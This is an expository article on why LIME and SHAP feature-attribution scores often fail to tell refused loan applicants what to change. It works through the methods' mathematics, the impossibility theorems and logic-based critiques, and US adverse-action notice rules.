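# Why LIME and SHAP scores often fail to tell people what to change

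## How LIME and SHAP score features, and what advice needs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each takes one case, such as a loan application, and gives each piece of information in it a score for how much it mattered to the model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Lenders in the United States typically use such scores to choose the reasons they give to refused applicants, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024).

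An applicant who receives such a list often wants to know what to change to get the loan next time. Whether the applicant can learn this from the scores depends on how LIME and SHAP compute them and on what advice has to contain.

### Models, features and predictions

A predictive model is a rule that turns a description of a case into an output, usually a number. Developers get one by running a training procedure on past cases with known outcomes. The items in the description, such as income, a pixel in an image or a word in an email, are the model's features. If f is the model and x is a case with features x_1, x_2 and so on, then f(x) is the model's prediction for that case.

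Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a fairly typical model, a random forest, on an extract from the 1994 US census. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, in this case 200. The model takes twelve features, including age, education and occupation, and returns the probability that a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Explanation methods exist because nobody can read 200 trees and see why one person got a low probability.

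The arithmetic is easier to follow on a toy model. Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 0.30 + 0.005 × income (in thousands) − 0.04 × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0.50. The average applicant earns 52,000, has missed one payment and scores 0.52. One applicant earns 40,000, has missed three payments and scores 0.38, so the lender refuses the application. The lender chose the 0.50 threshold, and it is not part of the model. In their usual form, LIME and SHAP explain the 0.38 and do not take the 0.50 as an input.

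### LIME

LIME replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one case, with a linear model that a person can read. It starts by making many altered copies of the case. For text it removes words at random, and for images it greys out patches. It runs every altered copy z through the original model and records the output f(z). It then gives each copy a weight π(z) that shrinks with the copy's distance D from the original:

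π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Finally LIME fits a linear model g to the recorded outputs, choosing the coefficients that make this sum, taken over all the copies, as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

z′ is a simplified description of the copy, a string of ones and zeros that marks which words or patches were kept. The coefficients are the scores, also called attributions, and a cap on how many can be non-zero keeps the result short.

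Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache get scores in favour of flu, and the absence of fatigue gets a score against it. A doctor can use these scores to judge whether to trust the diagnosis. They gave trust as the method's purpose, and none of its steps deals with what the patient or anyone else could change. They also warn that if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no short linear model that fits it faithfully.

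For tabular data, LIME by default cuts every numeric feature into quartiles (four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data), which changes what a score means. According to its documentation, it also draws 5,000 samples and displays up to ten features by default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what the default method computes. For each sample, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random for every feature and draws a value from it. It records a 1 if the case being explained falls in that range and a 0 otherwise, then fits the linear model to only those ones and zeros. A score for income therefore compares being in the applicant's own income range with being in another range. Two applicants who share every range get the same scores, apart from sampling noise.

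Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the original model is linear and there are enough samples, the score approaches the model's coefficient times the difference between the average value in the case's own bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose the four income bins in the toy example average 25, 40, 55 and 88 thousand. The refused applicant is in the bin that averages 40, and the other three averages have a mean of 56, so income scores 0.005 × (40 − 56) = −0.08. Someone on 35,000 in the same bin would also get −0.08.

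Patel switched the binning off, which makes each coefficient a slope, the change in output per standard deviation of the feature (a measure of how widely its values spread). If incomes have a standard deviation of 30,000, the same applicant's income now scores 0.005 × 30 = +0.15. The sign has flipped, although the model and the applicant are unchanged. Both scores are correct, because this income bracket lowers the output compared with the others (−0.08) and more income raises it (+0.15), but only the slope bears directly on which way to change income.

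The "local" in LIME's name is only loosely accurate for tabular data. With binning on, a sample that falls outside the case's bin on m of the n features gets the weight exp(−m / 2ν²), where ν is the kernel width, 0.75 × √n by default. A sample that shares no bins with the case (m = n) therefore gets a weight of exp(−0.89), or about 0.41, compared with 1 for a sample that shares them all.

### SHAP

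SHAP borrows from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953 proposed a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP the features are the players, and the payout is the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. The score of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of features. S is a set of features that leaves out j, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, so the bracket on the right is the change in that average when feature j is also known.

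If the features of the case are revealed one at a time in random order, the fraction on the left is the probability that exactly the features in S are revealed before j. A SHAP score is thus the average change in the output when j is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

A model built for twelve features cannot run on five, so the ones not yet revealed need substitute values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected prediction given the known features. To make this computable, they suggest treating the features as independent of one another. Under that assumption, KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, fills each gap with values from background data (a set of reference cases), runs the model on every filled-in row and averages the outputs. Patel used 40 real rows from the census data as background and sampled 1,500 of the 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve features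 for each explanation. That comes to about 60,000 filled-in rows for one person's scores. Some of those rows will describe people who could hardly exist, because nothing keeps the background values consistent with the person's own.

KernelSHAP is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that replacing LIME's closeness weights with particular weights that depend only on how many features are present makes a LIME-style weighted regression return exactly the Shapley scores. They argued for this change because, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley scores meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

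The adding-up condition goes by the name of completeness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define it this way:

φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_n = f(x) − average of f over the background data

SHAP scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average prediction. In any single order of revealing the features, the output starts at the average prediction, when nothing is known, and ends at f(x), when everything is, so the jumps along the way must add up to that difference. Each feature's score is its average jump over all orders, so the scores have the same sum.

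For a linear model the whole formula collapses. Let f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n, where b is a constant and each w is a feature's weight, and fill gaps from background data as above. Before feature j comes out, its place in the sum holds w_j times the background mean of x_j. Afterwards it holds w_j times the person's own value. No other term moves, so the jump is the same whichever features came first, and averaging over orders changes nothing:

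φ_j = w_j × (x_j − mean of x_j)

Each score is a slope multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average applicant. In the toy example, income scores 0.005 × (40 − 52) = −0.06 and missed payments score −0.04 × (3 − 1) = −0.08. They add up to −0.14, which is the applicant's prediction of 0.38 minus the average prediction of 0.52. (For linear models, the 2017 paper gives b as the starting point of the sum, but the total is correct only if the starting point is the average prediction.)

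Two other kinds of attribution are common in the same literature, mostly for neural networks. The gradient is the list of slopes at the case, one per feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients because a feature's slope can be zero at the case even though the feature affected the output between a baseline and the case. The method averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the case, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value. Its scores also satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the case and at the baseline, but they can differ from Shapley scores. For example, if a model returns the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the full credit of 1 to the first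 feature, while the Shapley method gives each feature one half.

### What advice has to state

The refused applicant is 0.12 short of the threshold. Useful advice has to specify which feature to change, in which direction, by how much, and what else to change with it. It also has to establish whether the applicant can make the change and whether doing so will bring the result they want. Researchers use the word recourse for a change that a person can make and that turns the unwanted decision into the wanted one.

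Useful advice must at least include the direction in which to change a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues test whether attributions can provide this by reducing recourse to whether raising or lowering a given feature would help more. In practice, the size of the change matters just as much. The toy applicant needs an income of 64,000, so a rise to 60,000 would not change the decision. In a less simple model, changing a feature further can even undo the gain. Cheon and colleagues give a made-up example of a model that rejects a person with three loans, would approve them with two or none, but would reject them with one. If that person followed the advice "Reduce your loans" by paying off two, they would still be rejected.

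Sometimes an applicant needs to change more than one feature. If the toy applicant's pay rises by 16,000, the score reaches 0.46, and with one fewer missed payment it reaches 0.42. Both changes together bring it to 0.50, which is enough for a loan. Cheon and colleagues point out that some people have no single feature that would change their decision, either because they need to change two or more at once or because no change open to them would work, which is called a fixed prediction. They give the example of a model with two yes-or-no features, being at least 60 years old and having at least 60,000 in savings. The model approves only people under 60 who have the savings, so a 65-year-old will be refused however much they save. Honest advice would tell that applicant that no change open to them will get them approved.

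Whether a change is feasible depends on facts about the world that a model does not contain. Cheon and colleagues list the kinds of limits that arise in lending. People cannot change their age at will. A record of having made a recent payment can go from no to yes but not back. The number of late payments must be a whole number. Moving from "owns" to "rents" changes two columns of the data at once, and a person whose account history grows by five years also gets five years older. A method can apply these limits only after someone has specified them.

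A change that improves the model's prediction may not improve the actual outcome. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) consider how an insurer should explain a premium to a customer. They require a recommendation to be valid (the model predicts the improvement), actionable (it touches only what the customer controls) and reliable (the actual outcome is likely to meet the target). In one of their flood-insurance cases, moving a household's belongings to the upper floors cuts the model's predicted loss ratio, a measure of how costly claims will be, from 0.46 to 0.31. The recommendation is valid and actionable, but the upper limit of the model's 80 per cent prediction range after the move is 0.56, above the starting figure, so the household has little assurance that its risk has gone down.

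Fernandes Machado and Huang considered SHAP and LIME for this task but rejected them because both describe the prediction a customer received and neither is limited to features the customer can control. They instead chose counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of the case that would get a different result from the model.

### Who is asking

How much of that list matters depends on who wants the guidance. A person affected by a decision can change some of their own circumstances but not the model, so they need everything on the list. A professional who works with the model, such as a doctor or a loan officer, more often has to decide whether to accept a prediction or override it. The flu example fits that use well. But if the doctor then treats the patient based on the scores, the doctor also needs to know what effect the treatment will have in the real world.

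Attributions are better suited to advising developers, who can change the training data or the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out test data. For one post, the top-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from post headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows to clean the data, but removing the headers was not enough, because the classifier could still use the names of prolific posters.

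The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026) defines "actionable" broadly enough to cover all these people. Work that explains a model is actionable if it yields insights "that inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives", and a decision counts as an action only if people would not have made it otherwise. The paper notes that an older usage ties the word to recourse alone. LIME's religion example is actionable under the wider definition because it points to a repair, even though it would not help a person whose post the classifier had mislabelled.

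Orgad and colleagues grade the actionability of research papers along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely an action is spelled out, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. They do not require every paper to lead directly to an action. Both dimensions apply equally well to a single piece of advice. For example, "bring your income to 64,000" is much more concrete than "income counted against you." Validation requires evidence from outside the explanation, such as a record of what happened to applicants who made the change. The advice to move belongings upstairs is very concrete, but we would still need later claims from households that followed it to see whether it works.

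## What a single score per feature leaves out

Someone who wants a different decision needs to know a feature's slope and how far they are from the threshold. A SHAP score alone gives them neither, even in a linear model, where it is the slope times the difference between their value for the feature and the average applicant's.

### A loan refused by 20 points

Suppose a lender uses a linear model to give applicants points and approves anyone with at least 600. The average applicant has 670, but the lender refuses one who has 580. One of the model's four features, card use, is the share of a credit card's limit that the applicant has borrowed.

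| Feature | Applicant | Average | Slope (points) | SHAP score | Change that would reach 600 on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 3 years | 13 years | +5 per year | −50 | 4 more years |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −15 each | −30 | 2 fewer |
| Card use | 40% | 35% | −2 per percentage point | −10 | down to 30% |
| Income | average | average | +1 per $1,000 | 0 | $20,000 more |

The SHAP scores add up to −90, which is 580 minus 670. Credit history ranks first and income last. Yet the applicant could get the loan by cutting card use, which ranks third, to 30 per cent, or by earning 20,000 dollars more, even though income scores zero. Credit history would take four years to improve enough, and the applicant could only wait. Missed payments would have to fall by two, because one fewer raises the total only to 595, and the applicant can't undo a payment missed last year.

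Reversing the sign of each SHAP score gives the number of points the applicant would gain by becoming average on that feature. An average credit history would add 50 points. Average card use would add 10, for a total of 590. The applicant's income is already average. But people can go past the average, and the changes to card use and income here both do so. An applicant who took −10 to mean that changing card use could add at most 10 points would dismiss a change that works.

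If the lender lowered the threshold to 580, the same applicant would get the loan with the same SHAP scores. (How often real applicants receive lists that cannot help them is an empirical matter, which Cheon and colleagues measured on lending data.)

LIME does better here if the user switches off its binning, because its scores are then slopes per standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 8 years, 2 missed payments, 20 percentage points of card use and 30,000 dollars of income. LIME's scores are then about +40, −30, −40 and +30. Income no longer scores zero, and each sign shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the points. Dividing the missing 20 points by a score gives the change needed in standard deviations. Card use, for example, has to fall by half a standard deviation, or 10 percentage points.

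The applicant can do that division only if they also know the threshold and the standard deviations, which LIME's list of scores doesn't include. Credit history and card use also have equal slopes, although a person can pay down a card this month but can only wait for a credit history to lengthen. This model is linear, so its slopes hold for changes of any size, but in a nonlinear model a slope is a guide only to small changes.

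### Same scores, different advice

With a curved model, a SHAP score may not even show which direction to change a feature. Suppose x measures how far a patient's temperature is from normal, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a model's risk estimate is f(x) = |x|, so that a fever and a chill are equally bad. If the background data are spread evenly over the scale, the average estimate is 0.5. A patient at x = 0.6 has an estimate of 0.6 and a SHAP score of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. A patient at x = −0.6 has the same estimate and score, even though the first patient needs to cool down and the second needs to warm up.

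Dividing credit differently would not fix this. With only one feature, all the credit goes to it, so completeness (the adding-up condition) requires a score of +0.1 for both patients. The slopes do distinguish them, at +1 and −1. LIME finds those slopes if its samples stay close to the patient. If the samples spread evenly over the whole scale, the two arms of |x| cancel and the fitted slope is zero.

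Scores can also hide that two changes work only when made together. Suppose a lender approves applicants (output 1) only if they have both a steady job and a deposit, and refuses everyone else (output 0). If all four combinations are equally common in the background data, the average output is 1/4. Take an applicant with neither. Revealing the missing job first drops the expected output from 1/4 to 0, since approval is now impossible, and revealing the missing deposit afterwards changes nothing. In the other order, revealing the missing deposit causes the whole drop. Averaged over both orders, each condition scores −1/8. Getting only a job or only a deposit would leave the output at 0, but the applicant could reasonably conclude from these scores that either one is worth fixing.

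A second lender's model adds 1/4 to the chance of approval for each condition an applicant meets. The average output is again 1/4, and an applicant who meets neither condition again gets two scores of −1/8. At this lender, getting a job alone raises the chance of approval from 0 to 1/4. The two applicants would receive identical explanations, but getting a job alone would help only the applicant at the second lender.

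LIME's approach also has trouble here. A straight-line fit to the first lender's four combinations, all weighted equally, gives each condition a slope of +1/2, although meeting only one has no effect. This applicant needs to know that both changes are required, and a list with one number per feature can't show that.

### A proof that the problem is general

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such look-alike models exist for almost any question about how a model behaves near a case. Their result holds for any case, while earlier impossibility results, such as the one on the conflict between stable scores and recourse, concern cases near a decision boundary.

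They treat the use of an explanation as a choice between two hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis might be that raising a feature slightly raises the model's output, and the other that it lowers it. A person looks at the scores and picks a hypothesis by whatever rule they like, including rules with an element of chance. Specificity is the probability that they keep the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that they switch to the second when that is true. Both figures are for the worst case, meaning the model on which the person's rule does worst. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on each. Someone who always picks the second hypothesis gets 0 and 1. Either way the two figures add up to 1, and the theorem is that nobody can beat that total:

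specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but LIME and the plain gradient do not.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that some of the background data, even just one training example, lies outside the range in question. The second is that, for any behaviour near the case that the person wants to detect, the class of models includes some that behave that way nearby and continue in straight lines further off. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero,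 meet this second assumption at quite modest sizes.

The proof works because a complete method's scores depend on the average output over the background data, much of which may be far from the case. Whatever a model does near the case, one can change its outputs farther away until the average, and therefore the score, takes any chosen value. In the temperature example, the model |x| is rising at x = 0.6, and the score is +0.1. A second model can also give 0.6 at x = 0.6 but be falling there, from 0.7 at x = 0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0.7. To the right of that segment, it stays flat at 0.5. To the left, it follows a straight line down to about 0.27 at x = −1, chosen so that the average output is exactly 0.5 and the score is again +0.1. A person who sees only the score cannot tell which model produced it, yet they would need to move x in opposite directions under the two models to get the same change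 in output. With several features, linearity allows the same construction for each feature separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove the converse, that two models can behave identically near a case and still receive any two different scores. Looking at smaller changes does not help, because the background data do not move closer to the case. They prove that the gradient, by contrast, correctly separates features that matter from features that don't if the changes are small enough.

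Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study which eligibility rules a cancer trial could drop without changing its hazard ratio, a measure of how well patients survive. They took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the ratio. But a Shapley value is an average over many combinations of rules, so a rule that raises the ratio in some combinations and lowers it in others can average out at zero and still matter for the trial that someone actually runs. Bilodeau and colleagues object to the inference but did not reanalyse the trials, so the rules that Liu and colleagues judged to have no effect may well have none.

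### How typical the worst case is

The theorem concerns worst cases. It guarantees that any way of reading SHAP scores will fail on some model, but the scores could still be a decent guide to the models that lenders and hospitals actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer first with a calculation that averages over models. They take models of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and the coefficient a comes from a standard bell curve. This class is far too simple for the theorem to apply. They then ask how often, at x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs. Write m for the average of xⁿ over the background data, which they require to be between 1/2 and 1. The proof also takes the average of x to be zero. In that case:

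score = a(1 − m) − 1

slope = na − 1

The signs differ whenever a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). That range always includes everything from 1/2 to 2, and a value drawn from a standard normal distribution falls between those two numbers about 29 per cent of the time. Anyone who reads the direction off the sign will therefore be wrong in at least a quarter of cases. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and m = 1/2, the score is −0.5 and the slope is +1. The score suggests that the feature lowers the output, but raising the feature would raise the output. Wrong signs therefore don't require an exotic model, though this calculation covers only one point and one rather artificial family of curves.

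The experiments are closer to practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age). They also trained convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, on three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained each network's predictions for 20 test cases.

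They found the correct direction for each feature by moving it up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the network's output was higher on average above the original value or below it. Then they tried to predict that direction from the feature's score, guessing "up" whenever the score exceeded a cutoff, and repeated this for 40 cutoffs. In a second task, they used the size of the score to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

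SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case) did much better than guessing on only some of the tabular tasks. On images, no method did much better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a slope to stay about the same across the whole 10 per cent range.

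The version of LIME that did well in these experiments drew its samples from a narrow bell curve around the case and used no bins, so its scores were estimates of slopes. Its good results are evidence in favour of slopes, and they don't carry over to the binned scores that LIME gives for tabular data by default.

The poor results for SHAP also need a caveat, because guessing "up" from a high score is a crude way to read it. An applicant in the loan example who followed this rule would shorten their credit history, because history scores −50. Even in a linear model, a SHAP score has the opposite sign to the slope for every feature on which the applicant is below average. SHAP would therefore do about as badly as chance on this test even if every model were linear. This may also be why integrated gradients did better with a baseline at each feature's minimum than with one at the average. No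 case falls below the minimum, so in a linear model the score never has the wrong sign. People do read scores this way, though. Bilodeau and colleagues took their rule from two papers on fairness that use attributions to choose which features to adjust. The theorem also covers more careful readings, including those that take into account which side of the average the applicant is on.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere. A reader who knows that the model is linear and knows the averages can divide each SHAP score by the applicant's distance from the average to get the slope. For credit history, that gives −50 / −10 = +5 points a year. The applicant's income is average, so the same calculation for income gives zero divided by zero, and the applicant still would not find out that a raise would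 win the loan.

Another defence is that people rarely look at one case alone. Analysts often plot a feature's SHAP scores against its values for hundreds of cases, which can show whether the scores rise or fall as the value increases. For income in the loan model, the plot would be a rising line, with this applicant at the point where it crosses zero. For the temperature model, it would be a V, and a patient could see which side they were on. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about what one can learn from the scores for a single case.

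A plot helps less with the lender who requires both a job and a deposit. Applicants with a job have job scores of +1/8 or +3/8, and those without one have −1/8 or −3/8, so the plot correctly shows that a job tends to count in an applicant's favour. But if an applicant with neither gets a job, their job score rises from −1/8 to +1/8, their deposit score falls from −1/8 to −3/8, and the output stays at 0. Refused applicants also normally receive a list of reasons for their own case rather than the lender's plots.

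### Running the model on the changed case

Someone with access to the model can skip the scores and try the change. In the loan example, running the model once with card use set to 30 per cent shows whether that change would alter the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general, because repeated runs of the model can often answer a precisely stated question directly.

They work out the cost for the task of checking whether a group of features affects the output at all. The procedure picks n random settings of the features within the range of interest, runs the model on each and reports an effect only if it sees one. It therefore never raises a false alarm, and its specificity is perfect. Its sensitivity, the chance of catching a real effect in the worst case, is

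1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)^p)^n

where p is the number of features in the group, δ is how far each may move, ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. Their example has ten features, such as ten pixels in the watermark on an X-ray, with δ = 5 per cent, ε = 1 per cent and L = 1. The fraction in brackets is then 0.4, and 0.4 to the power of ten is about 0.0001, so each random setting has roughly one chance in 10,000 of revealing the effect. They put the cost of catching more than 90 per cent of real effects at roughly 20,000 runs.

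That is fewer than the 60,000 or so filled-in rows behind each of Patel's SHAP explanations. But the number of runs depends heavily on how many features have to change together. By the same formula, a single feature needs five runs, and 20 features need about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no procedure that only queries the model can do much better in the worst case, though a smarter search might for models with more structure. For a loan with a handful of features that the applicant could change, the computation is small for a lender, but the applicant usually can't run it because the lender has the model.

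### Irrelevant features with high scores

Researchers who use formal logic to explain models raise a separate criticism. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that even exact Shapley scores, computed without sampling error, can rank features that are irrelevant to a decision above relevant ones.

The argument depends on the definition of a relevant feature. A set of features guarantees the decision in a given case if fixing them at their current values keeps the decision the same, whatever happens to the other features. The set is an abductive explanation if no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of changes that would alter the decision and in which every change is needed. So nobody ever needs to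 change an irrelevant feature to get a different result.

Marques-Silva and Huang give the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. In the case being explained, all four features are 0, so the output is 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone would change the output to 1, while changing feature 1 alone would leave it at 0. The Shapley scores are +0.17 for feature 1 and −0.12 for each of the others, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute terms.

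They anticipate the reply that the sign makes the difference, and reject it because feature 1 plays no part in either producing the 0 or changing it. But the reply has some force for someone looking for recourse. If output 1 means approval, the three features that count against the applicant are the three worth changing, and feature 1 has to stay at 0 for any of those changes to work, so a positive score describes it fairly. Changing two of the three would bring the output back to 0, though, and three equal scores of −0.12 don't show that the applicant should change only one.

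*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example that is harder to dismiss. Two features both equal 1, and the output is 1. Changing feature 1 to 0 raises the output to 1.5, while changing feature 2 to 0 leaves it at 1. Yet feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 0.25. Feature 1 scores 0 because revealing it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and these changes of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed models with the same defect whose outputs vary continuously and never faster than a fixed rate, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no rules.

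Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one case. The problem is less frequent for any one person, because each function has 16 cases and only one has to show the problem for the function to count. About 10 per cent of the 1,048,544 cases show it, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in fewer than 0.2 per cent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds a general method for constructing functions in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one.

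Because enumerated functions are not trained models, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines small models based on published examples and public data. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 19.7 per cent of the possible cases. The share was about 17 per cent in a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, and 11.5 to 33.3 per cent in five models built from public datasets. These calculations, like those for the four-feature functions, treat every combination of inputs as equally likely. In real data some combinations are common and others never occur, so the rates for actual patients or applicants could be higher or lower.

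Huang and Marques-Silva also answer objections they had met. One is that their definition of relevance is arbitrary, and they reply that logicians have used it since the 1990s. Another is that other versions of Shapley scores, which compare the case with a fixed baseline, might do better. They reply that those versions did worse in their first experiments. Some critics had also called the examples contrived. In response, Huang and Marques-Silva point to the published models and add that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory.

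Huang and Marques-Silva reject the remaining objection, that relevance and Shapley scores are different measures and so a mismatch between them is no fault in either. They say they cannot see what a score could mean if it gives zero to a decisive feature and the top rank to a useless one. They also quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of Shapley values for explaining predictions, who promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero.

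The objection is mathematically correct. Shapley scores follow the rule that a feature gets zero if it makes no difference for any combination of the other features. Feature 2 in the two-feature example does make a difference when feature 1 is 0, so its score of 0.25 breaks no rule. It contributes to the gap between this prediction and the average, which SHAP divides among the features. But a person who reads "importance" as "what would have changed my result" will misread this example, even though the score is correct by its own definition. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) work from game theory and also consider it debatable whether the rules that justify Shapley values are relevant to scoring features.

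Defenders of SHAP mostly appeal to its usefulness. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that acknowledges the method's limitations but points to its contributions to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and to the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues more broadly against what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. It accepts criticisms of this kind mainly as guidance for research. That position is sensible for an analyst who can check a suspicious score against other evidence, but a refused applicant with a list of four reasons has no way to do so.

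In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing what goes into it. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't, rather than an average prediction. A feature then scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

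One study compared the feature rankings from its own tool, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. It reports essentially no correlation, but the average overlap varied from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0.37 or less on census data and zero on handwritten digits. The comparison cannot show which ranking is more useful, because nuSHAP's scores are designed to match the study's own notion of relevance. For complex models, nuSHAP also checks relevance only against a sample of cases, so a feature that looks irrelevant in the sample might matter outside it.

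The corrected scores would remove one source of bad advice, the high ranking of features that nobody needs to change. They still wouldn't show in which direction to change a feature, or by how much. Both patients in the temperature example would get a score of 1. The applicant with neither a job nor a deposit would get 1/2 for each, because lacking either one guarantees a refusal. The applicant couldn't learn from these scores that getting only one would achieve nothing.

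## What rejected loan applicants are told, and how often it could help them

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, but not to tell them what to change. In the EU, the Court of Justice has suggested that companies could also explain how different data would have changed the result. Cheon and colleagues used public lending data to measure how often a list of reasons built from SHAP or LIME scores would include anything that could get the applicant approved.

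### The reasons a US lender must give

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Its reasons must be specific. The text of the rule, which BankersOnline reproduces, makes it insufficient to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The details are in the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B.)

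The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that their residence was too short, but "number of credit accounts" would leave many applicants unsure whether they had too many or too few.

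Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may give as its reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. That average may be for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

If the points add up, the first method is the same calculation as SHAP with all applicants as the background data. SHAP would therefore select credit history, missed payments and card use for the applicant who had 580 points and needed 600, and leave out income.

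The second method compares the applicant with people who barely got in. Suppose those people average seven years of credit history, two missed payments, 45 per cent card use and incomes 5,000 dollars below the overall average, which gives them exactly 600 points. The applicant is now 20 points behind on history and 15 behind on missed payments, but 10 ahead on card use and 5 ahead on income. These differences add up to the missing 20 points, which the SHAP scores did not. But the list is now worse as advice, because it no longer includes card use and income, the two things the applicant could realistically change. The applicant already does better on both than the typical person who barely passed.

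Other parts of the commentary confirm that a reason need not be something the applicant can change. If a lender automatically refuses minors or people who have declared bankruptcy, it must disclose that specific factor. It must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one such as "age of automobile", and even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. When a credit score played a part, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles the applicant to up to four key factors behind that score, or five in some cases. The lender cannot substitute those factors for its own reasons.

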